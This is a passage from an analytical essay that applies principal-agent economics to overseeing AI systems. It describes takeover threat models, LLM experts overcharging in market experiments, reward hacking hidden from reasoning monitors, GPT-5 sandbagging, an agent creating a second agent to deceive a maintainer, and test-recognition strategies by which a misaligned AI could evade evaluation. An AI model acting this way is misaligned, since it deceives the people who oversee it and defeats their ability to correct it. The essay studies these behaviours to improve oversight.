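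Explaining a result is also a different skill from finding it, so a correct proof can come without a clear explanation, and someone who did none of the work can sometimes supply one. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. A computer had checked the proof, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that humans had so far understood almost none of the 372 proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that Fortnow then asked Claude, a rival company's model, for a better version and got one.

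Disclosure is a weaker test than explanation. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, wonders what reviewers should do with an author's statement about using AI, since reviewers should check every paper for errors anyway. If the statement doesn't affect the reviewers' decision, authors have no reason to lie, but reviewers have little use for it. Fortnow expects that once departments judge people by such statements, some people will write deliberately misleading ones.

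STOC's reviewers are experts who can tell a good explanation from a fluent one. A manager who can't may favour the most confident speaker, and a specialist who knows the manager's opinion may just explain why it is right. The manager can protect herself a little by asking for predictions she can check later. A supervisor in a tobacco factory couldn't judge whether a machine needed a new bearing, but he could ask the maintenance worker how long the repair would take and how long the machine would then run. One wrong answer might be bad luck, but after fifty repairs the supervisor would have some idea of whose answers to trust.

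## Do agency problems get worse when the agent is a more capable AI?

A supervisor in a tobacco factory couldn't repair the machines, but he was probably about as clever as the man who could. People who supervise AI may not be as clever as the AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared them to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). The economist Robin Hanson had used a similar comparison to argue the opposite in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse by choosing cleverer ones.

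### The dispute between Hanson and Christiano

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will make it much easier to pursue goals we can measure than goals we can't. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but it can't use trial and error to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly score the result. Christiano fears that institutions will therefore do better on their measures while achieving less of what they want. Police forces might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security, and advisers might convince investors that their money had done some good when it hadn't. He also fears that some AI systems will come to seek influence, behave well as long as that helps them get it, and then take control.

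Hanson replied that research on principals and agents does not support this fear. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more of the agent's actions are hidden, when results depend more on luck, and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Their models usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly, yet the principal's losses tend to be modest. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who got twice as much from her agents would lose about twice as much to them and still be better off overall.

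Christiano has since become more worried. In November 2026 he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put it at about 10 percent over the next year. These are personal estimates that depend heavily on how fast AI is improving, which models of agency don't include.

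### What could a cleverer miner do?

Agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the minimum that would make the job worth doing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden effort with a gold mine, and a version of that example shows what Hanson and Christiano disagree about.

Suppose a miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold. His chance of the larger find is two-thirds if he works hard and one-third if he doesn't. Hard work costs him $10, and the owner can't see whether he does it. A bonus of $30 for each large find is just enough to make him work hard. He then earns $20 on average, which leaves him a rent of $10 after the cost of his effort. The owner is $480 better off on average than if she paid no bonus.

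Now suppose a cleverer miner can sometimes make a small find look like a large one, and the owner discovers this only after she has paid. Disguising a find takes him no effort, so she must offer a larger bonus to make hard work worthwhile.

| Small finds he can disguise | Bonus needed | Miner's average rent | Owner's average gain from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $10 | $480 |
| 50% | $60 | $40 | $450 |
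| 90% | $300 | $280 | $210 |
| 95% | $600 | $580 | −$90 |

The rent stays small until the miner can disguise nearly everything, and then it rises steeply. But an owner who knows the miner can disguise finds can't end up worse off than she would be without a bonus, because she can stop offering one. If she doesn't know, and he can disguise 95 percent of small finds, she keeps offering the $30 bonus, he stops working hard, and she wastes $29 on average. She loses so little because the worst the miner can do in this example is be lazy and lie about it.

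In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made a similar point in reply to Hanson. Most models pair Hanson's perfectly rational agents with equally rational principals, who know everything the agents could do and design contracts accordingly. These models therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an unforeseen disaster is. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

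Carlier and Davidson also warned that a small change in the models' assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Most models assume that a court will enforce the contract, which might not be true of an AI system powerful enough to resist. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, build up influence over many years and use it against people later. Economists' models leave out this risk because they measure the rents agents earn, not how agents use them.

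Hanson replied that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that those who think AI is different should build models that show it. That is a reasonable request, but the existing models still aren't evidence about agents who can think of things their principals can't.

Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about borrowing from economics. They argue that the same problems arise when one AI model assigns work to others. The supervising model can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and checking it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. They sort deceptive AI behaviour into economists' categories. A model that secretly works against its instructions is a case of hidden action, while one that behaves well until people trust it is hiding what type of agent it is. They recommend research into remedies such as audits, reputation systems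 and contests, but don't test any. To use pay as a remedy, a designer would have to know what an AI model values. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could replace a wage.

### AI experts in the laboratory market

In two experiments, language models played the laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues had tested on students, with the same treatment costs and benefits. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, play all four experts and all four clients for a single round. He told some experts to maximise their own earnings, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, and some to maximise what the two earned together. He gave the rest no objective. He ran 40 markets for each combination of objective and rule.

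Every client in these markets approached an expert when there was liability, and none did without it. The clients' caution was mostly justified, because experts with no objective or a selfish one usually planned to cheat where the rules allowed it. The other two objectives made experts mostly honest when there were no rules. Under liability, however, experts whose objective was to maximise joint earnings overcharged 92 percent of the time, since overcharging only moves money from the client to the expert and leaves their total unchanged.

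Erlei also ran the market with about 300 people in each role, and then with human clients and a selfish Claude as the expert. He tried three versions of Claude. One had only the instructions, one also had data from earlier AI markets, and one had data from the human market.

| Share of the highest possible income achieved | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 61% | 37–38% |
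| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% |

Only 15 to 20 percent of the human experts chose to overcharge. With neither rule, 66 percent of clients approached a human expert, but no more than half approached an AI expert. Under verifiability, the version of Claude with human data set prices with equal markups, and clients approached it as often as they approached human experts. It then gave every client the cheap treatment, although honest treatment would have been just as profitable.

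In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to Claude, and most did. In half of their games, they could also choose its objective. With neither rule, when clients couldn't see the AI's objective, 53 percent picked an expert with a selfish AI, probably because its prices were lower. When clients could see the objective, only 11 percent did, and the share who picked an AI that maximised joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent. The market's income rose from 52 to 74 percent of the highest possible. But experts earned the most when every AI was selfish and clients couldn't see this, so they may not disclose objectives voluntarily. Disclosure also helps only if clients can trust that the AI has the stated objective and will follow it.

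*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* repeated the AI-only markets with GPT-5.1 and added versions that lasted 16 rounds. In the single-round markets, liability again led every client to take part. In the 16-round markets, experts cut their prices and most clients soon took part even without liability, but many experts kept cheating. The clients looked at the low prices and ignored what they could infer from the markups about the expert's incentives.

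The table compares the longer markets that had neither rule to the students in Dulleck and colleagues' study. The first figure in each pair is for clients who couldn't recognise experts from earlier rounds, and the second is for clients who could.

| Experts | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73%, 64% | 79%, 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100%, 87% | 62%, 100% |
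| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100%, 100% | 99%, 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2%, 5% | 4%, 21% |
| GPT-5.1, joint earnings | 6%, 3% | 7%, 7% |

The objective mattered far more than reputation. Markets with the two less selfish objectives achieved 85 to 89 percent of the possible gains, compared with 13 or 14 percent for the students. But experts who maximised joint earnings charged so little that they lost money, which no real business could sustain.

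When clients could recognise experts, total income was lower with selfish experts and higher with experts that had no objective, but neither difference is good evidence about the effect of reputation. Selfish experts gave everyone the cheap treatment, which should solve half of all problems. The reported earnings imply that it solved about 69 percent when clients couldn't recognise experts and 48 percent when they could, so the clients who couldn't recognise experts probably just had more small problems.

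Neither experiment varied the capability gap. The expert was simply told which problem the client had, and when both sides were AI, the same model played both. The results show that two fairly capable models often cheated when nobody told them to care about the client, but not that a more capable model would cheat more.

### How much can role-play tell us?

The prompts told the models to "pretend" to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy. Where there was no liability, the prompts also reminded experts that they had no legal duty to solve the client's problem. A model could easily treat this as a game in which bluffing is fair, and people who bluff at poker may still be honest at work. So the experts with no objective were not acting under neutral conditions.

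When the clients were human, Erlei told Claude in the prompt that real people's money was at stake, and Claude still cheated. But Erlei had also told it to care only about the expert's earnings, so we don't know how it would have treated real people without that instruction. The result is still a useful warning, because a company might well tell an AI salesperson to maximise revenue.

Tests that are closer to ordinary work show large differences between models. The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often 20 models took a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports rates from 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra is one of the most capable models available, so cheating doesn't necessarily increase with capability. But a low rate could also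 mean that a model recognised the test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust to what the evaluator wants.

Christiano also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. Field reports that when a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that an AI agent may try to deceive the person checking its work even when no one has asked it to play a dishonest expert.

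### Training for approval

Christiano's concern about measurable goals applies to preference training, which he helped to invent. A model writes two answers to a question and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

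1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should therefore win 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the first model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If raters like a correct answer and a convincing wrong one equally, both get the same score. The training can then improve what raters notice at the expense of what they miss, as can happen when a doctor gets a bonus for the measurable part of the job.

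Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that preference training made models more convincing but not more often correct. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. After the training, people were 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question and 18 points more likely to accept a wrong program. Some of the trained models' answers contained made-up evidence, and some of their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people were likely to try.

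Those models are now old, and the raters were in a hurry. Developers now also rely more on automatic graders, such as programs that test a model's code, and confident prose doesn't affect their results. But since late 2024, researchers have documented many cases of models exploiting flaws in these graders. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

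### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can check the reasoning as well as the answer. *CoT Monitoring*, by researchers at OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning, and that this worked much better than looking only at its actions. A weaker overseer can therefore catch a stronger agent misbehaving if the agent writes down what it is doing.

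Training can remove this advantage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. But signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

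If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that appeared in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number that didn't appear there rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting slightly better.

This small run did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

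Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of pressure in about 8 percent of training episodes. A penalty may have this effect even if it doesn't target cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with the common penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. The earlier behaviour presumably included honest-sounding reasoning, so the penalty would have encouraged the models to keep writing it.

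### How quickly does oversight fail?

Joshua Engels and colleagues tried in 2025 to measure how an overseer's chances depend on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker model and a stronger one and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *D*, the weaker one wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The weaker player wins 24 percent of the time when it is 200 rating points behind, 9 percent at 400 points and 1 percent at 800. But a model's rating as an overseer can differ from its rating for general ability. Engels and colleagues found that skill at each game rises with general ability, at a rate that differs between games. They assumed that this skill levels off for very weak and very strong models.

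They then estimated how often oversight would succeed with a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a stronger one, which then checks the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the two ends of the chain, the estimated chance of success was 52 percent for debates, 14 percent for the party game Mafia, 10 percent for finding a flaw hidden in code and 9 percent for a war game. The chances fell further as the gap grew. These are stylised games, and the models are now out of date, so the percentages don't apply directly to current systems. But the differences between the games suggest that an overseer who can turn a job into something like a debate may do much better than one who has to search for a hidden flaw, even if the capability gap is the same.

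Oversight can also fail when the overseer can judge the work but trusts the AI too much. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

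The other doctors had sound advice on every case, so part of the difference may come from losing useful help rather than from deferring to bad advice. A third group with no AI would have helped separate these explanations. A doctor can write down her own diagnosis before she looks at the recommendation, so that she notices when they disagree.

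## What changes when the agent can be copied, reset and tested at will?

Each doctor in the Pakistani trial diagnosed six cases, once each. An overseer can have a language model diagnose the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time and erasing the model's memory in between, which nobody can do with a human expert. AI systems differ from human experts in several ways that matter to a principal, and not all of these differences favour her.

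| Difference | How it helps the principal | How it can hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | She can test one copy and use another | Every copy has the same faults |
| Erasable memory | The agent can't compare jobs to work out which were tests | It can't learn from its mistakes either |
| Cheap repeated testing | She can afford thousands of tests | Models may learn to recognise tests they have read about in training |
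| Adjustable goals | The developer can train it to care about clients | She can't easily check that the training worked |
| No wealth or career | It needs no wage | Fines and dismissal may not deter it |

The first three mostly help. The patient in Zurich saw each dentist only once. Someone testing an AI system could show the same X-ray to one model 180 times, vary the patient's clothes in the description, and measure how much the clothes affect its answers. She could then put an identical copy to work. The results would still mislead her if the model behaved differently on real jobs.

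### How many jobs have to be tests?

Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating on a real job and loses 100 if it cheats on a planted test, a job whose right answer the overseer already knows. She catches all cheating on tests and none on real jobs. If the agent can't tell tests from real jobs and a share *t* of jobs are tests, an agent that cheats gains 10(1 − *t*) and loses 100*t* per job on average. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once tests make up about 9 percent of jobs.

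Now suppose the agent recognises nine tests in ten and never mistakes a real job for a test. It can behave well on the tests it recognises and cheat on everything else. If 50 of 100 jobs are tests, 55 jobs look real to the agent, including 5 tests. By cheating on all 55, it would gain 500 and lose 500, so the overseer needs to make half of all jobs tests to remove the net gain from cheating.

In general, if cheating gains *g*, being caught costs *L* and the agent recognises a share *r* of tests, the necessary share of tests is

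*t* = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *r*)*L*)

| Tests the agent recognises | Tests needed if being caught costs 100 | Tests needed if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% |

A hospital could hardly fill half of a surgeon's week with fake patients. An AI developer might be able to afford the computing time to fill half of an agent's work with tests, but would also need many realistic jobs with known answers. Some of these are easy to make, because hiding a fault in a program takes less skill than finding one. But if nobody can write a test for some kind of job, such as choosing the best research plan, an agent that realises this can cheat on those jobs without risk.

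### What counts as a penalty for an AI?

During training, the loss of 100 can be a low score. Training makes the behavior that led to that score less likely, so the calculation can work even if the model doesn't fear anything.

The overseer of a deployed model can withdraw it, retrain it, delete it or give it less computing time. These actions penalize the model only if they interfere with its goals. A model whose only goal is to finish today's job loses nothing if it is withdrawn next week, but one with a longer-term goal could lose the chance to pursue it. Retraining might also change the goal itself.

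Such a model also has a reason to hide whatever would lead to the penalty. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The goals that testers gave the model strongly affected how deceptive it was, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 had such a goal of its own.

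An overseer could instead penalise the company that built the AI, which does have money and customers to lose. The company would then have a reason to train the model to behave, but it would have the same difficulty telling whether it had succeeded.

### Testing an agent that can't remember

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) assume that the principal can't penalize the AI and can only decide whether to deploy it. The AI may be aligned with her or misaligned. A misaligned AI's payoff is 0 if she never deploys it. If she does, its payoff is −1 for doing the job well and *R* for doing it badly.

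Suppose she runs *N* tests, erases the AI's memory after each one, and deploys it only if it passes them all. Every job looks the same to the AI, so it has to choose one probability *p* of behaving well that applies to both tests and the real job. A misaligned AI's average payoff is

*p*^*N* × (*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*)

The first part is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what the real job is then worth to it. If it always behaves badly, it never gets the real job. If it always behaves well, it gets the job but hates doing it. Its best choice is *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1), which gives these chances of passing:

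| Tests | Misaligned AI passes if *R* = 1 | Misaligned AI passes if *R* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| 20 | Almost never | 0.4% |

An aligned AI always passes, so with enough tests the principal can distinguish it from a misaligned one almost perfectly. If good work is valuable enough compared with the harm from bad work, she may want to deploy a misaligned AI that behaves well most of the time. She can encourage that behavior by committing in advance to accept a few failed tests.

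These results depend on the misaligned AI disliking good behaviour. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real jobs. A misaligned assistant gains from writing insecure code but loses nothing by writing secure code. Its best plan is to insert a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests and, if it passes, inserts about 10 flaws in the real jobs. With 10,000 tests, it would still have a 37 percent chance of passing, but would then insert only about one flaw. More tests would reduce the harm without catching more misaligned assistants.

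Memory matters most when the principal can't commit to a plan. Suppose she will run at most ten tests on an AI that remembers them. After ten tests the AI knows that the next job is real, so a misaligned AI will pass all ten and then behave badly. She therefore learns nothing from the passes, and if she was too worried to deploy the AI at the start, she still won't deploy it. But if she will never deploy it after ten tests, the last point at which she might deploy it is after nine, and the same reasoning applies there and at every earlier stage. Chen and colleagues show that the tests are useless under these conditions. If she can commit, she can choose the number of tests at random, which keeps even an AI with a perfect memory uncertain about whether the next job is real.

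### What if something gives the test away?

Tests can reveal a misaligned AI even if they aren't perfectly realistic. In Chen and colleagues' model, the principal can identify one after enough tests, as long as anything the AI might see on a real job also has some chance of appearing in a test.

A misaligned AI can wait to misbehave until it sees something that could appear only in a real job, such as a news story from that morning, which can't be in a test written last month. Kovařík and colleagues show that if real jobs often contain such signs, the AI may do best to behave well until it sees one, and then no number of tests will catch it. If tests are often identifiable and real jobs rarely are, a job with no identifying signs is probably real. The AI may then misbehave whenever it sees no signs, and some of those jobs will be tests that can catch it. An overseer may therefore gain more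 by removing the signs that identify real jobs than by removing those that identify tests.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an AI that can do harm in a way the overseer won't recognise. It can do this in every test and still pass. Repeated testing therefore doesn't close the capability gap, because the overseer still has to be able to recognise bad work.

### Running a copy to see what it will do

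A principal may be able to run a copy of an AI on the decision she is about to delegate. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company share a profit of $50,000. If the company has told it to steal, the company gets all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run a copy and see what the AI would do, and the AI can't tell when it is being simulated.

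In one equilibrium, the company makes the AI dishonest 7 percent of the time. Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If she could not check, she would keep her money in the bank.

If checking cost only $1,000, the AI would be dishonest 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still check five times in six, because how often she has to check depends on what the company can gain by stealing, which hasn't changed. If checking cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would no longer exist. Whatever checking costs, there is also a second equilibrium in which the company is usually dishonest and Alice stays away without checking.

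Kovařík and colleagues show that being able to simulate an agent helps both sides when lack of trust is the only obstacle, but can make both worse off when their cooperation depends on the agent keeping something private.

### How often do models recognise tests?

All of these methods work better if the AI can't tell a test from a real job, and many models are fairly good at telling them apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions to find out which ones the models thought were tests. They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real job. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the results ranged from 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested did best in each of the Anthropic,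 OpenAI and Google families, and all three companies have released more capable models since.

A model with a score of 89 percent can flag nine tests in ten only by also flagging about a third of real jobs, if its ratings of tests and real jobs follow bell curves of equal width. If it behaves well on every job it flags, the share of tests needed in the earlier example falls from 50 to about 40 percent. But a model that cheats only on the jobs it is most certain are real would be harder to deter.

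Some models not only recognise a test when asked but also think about it unprompted during a job. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. The same work examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones.

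OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced tests of their alignment. But researchers can intervene inside a model, which they can't do with a mechanic. Li and colleagues review several studies in which strengthening or weakening the internal signals associated with suspecting a test changed how safely the model behaved. An overseer could use this method to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on that suspicion.

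### Models that think about their own training

Erasing a model's memory of earlier jobs does not erase what it knows about how developers train models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe a pattern they noticed while reading transcripts of routine tests. Without any prompting, the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce whatever it did, so that misbehaving now would make later misbehaviour more likely. It took this into account when deciding what to do.

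In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that its goals survived, then pursue them later. This resembles a worker who behaves well now to protect future job prospects, except that the later jobs would go to the model's successors. Training meant to adjust the model's goals might then mainly teach it when to hide them.

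Højmark and Newman suspect that this habit came from training that rewarded GLM-5.3 for working out how graders would score it. They urge developers to look for such reasoning throughout training and to disclose any they find.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An overseer who doesn't trust one model can ask another but, as with the two mechanics, their agreement proves less if they share mistakes.

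Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| When two models are both wrong | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if they guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a second model from another company helped only a little. After accounting for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

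Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, an answer they agree on will be wrong about 2 percent of the time. If they pick the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, that share rises to nearly 4 percent. If they also tend to get the same questions wrong, with the correlation of 0.5 used for the mechanics, it reaches 9 percent.

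Some of the measured agreement may be misleading. Exam writers often choose wrong options that will tempt people, so random guessing is a low baseline. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When two good models both give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, they appear to share an error, and this would affect the most accurate models most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and found the same trend among 130 models. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, from the Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct. But on multiple-choice versions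 of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some correct answers wrong. This second error matters most when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, since training the stronger model on those judgements could teach it to repeat the weaker one's mistakes.

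However, differences between the two models can help. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers and found that the strong models improved more on tasks where the two were less alike before training.

### Can models expose each other's mistakes?

An overseer can ask one model to find fault with another's work instead of looking for agreement. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two opposing debaters chose them.

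Later experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people play all the roles. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without help. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, whereas preference training had taught single models to defend wrong answers more convincingly.

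Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that weaker models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater capability, which is closer to the problem of supervising a superior AI.

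Critics have the simpler task of pointing out flaws without arguing for another answer. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Reviewers preferred its criticism to that of paid human experts in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

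More recent experiments have tested debate on subjects where judges already hold opinions. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. The judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after two models debated a claim than after one model advised them. Judges who were sceptical of mainstream science improved less.

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Christiano and Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a mistake, and the honest one may know the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules and proved that these would avoid the problem under certain assumptions. But a proof about ideal debaters doesn't show that language models will behave like them.

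Debate may also fail if both debaters are copies of a model that believes the wrong answer, because the one assigned the right answer may argue for it badly. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a debate, so these experiments can't directly test debate on questions nobody can answer.

### What copying does to contests, reputation and power

A prize may not motivate two identical copies competing for it. If each expects the other to work as hard as it does, each expects an even chance of winning regardless of its effort. An overseer who wants a contest to motivate AI agents should therefore use different models, or copies with different instructions.

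Developers can still use contests between copies to train a model, by having it attempt the same problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that score above average. The copies don't have to want to win, because training selects successful behaviour. All the attempts are at the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out, as a wet winter did for the bridge inspectors. But if the judge prefers confident summaries, the model will learn to write more of them.

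Copying makes a model's reputation more informative but also easier to damage. Customers judge a garage by a few dozen reviews, while thousands of copies of one model can build up a record in a day. If one copy is caught committing fraud, the developer can lose customers everywhere. But the record applies only to one version of the model, which the developer may soon retrain or replace. A copy that doesn't care about future jobs also has no reason of its own to protect the record.

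*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an agent with selective memory can avoid some of the inefficiency that reputation causes. The honest mechanic did useless tune-ups because he knew how many engines he had just replaced. If he couldn't remember, he wouldn't know when his reputation was in danger, and might do the right repair.

Copying also weakens the kind of power that maintenance workers had in Crozier's tobacco factories, because a principal with a saved copy of an AI can go back to an earlier version or replace a copy that refuses to work.

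The model may still be hard to replace. If only one model can do a job, replacing one copy with another doesn't give the principal an alternative, and whoever controls the model has the power that comes from being hard to replace. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access to every copy at once. A company that depends on one model can protect itself by keeping a second model that can do the work and by requiring records that other models and people can follow. Without such records, it may end up with software that only one model can repair, much as the factories had machines but no drawings.
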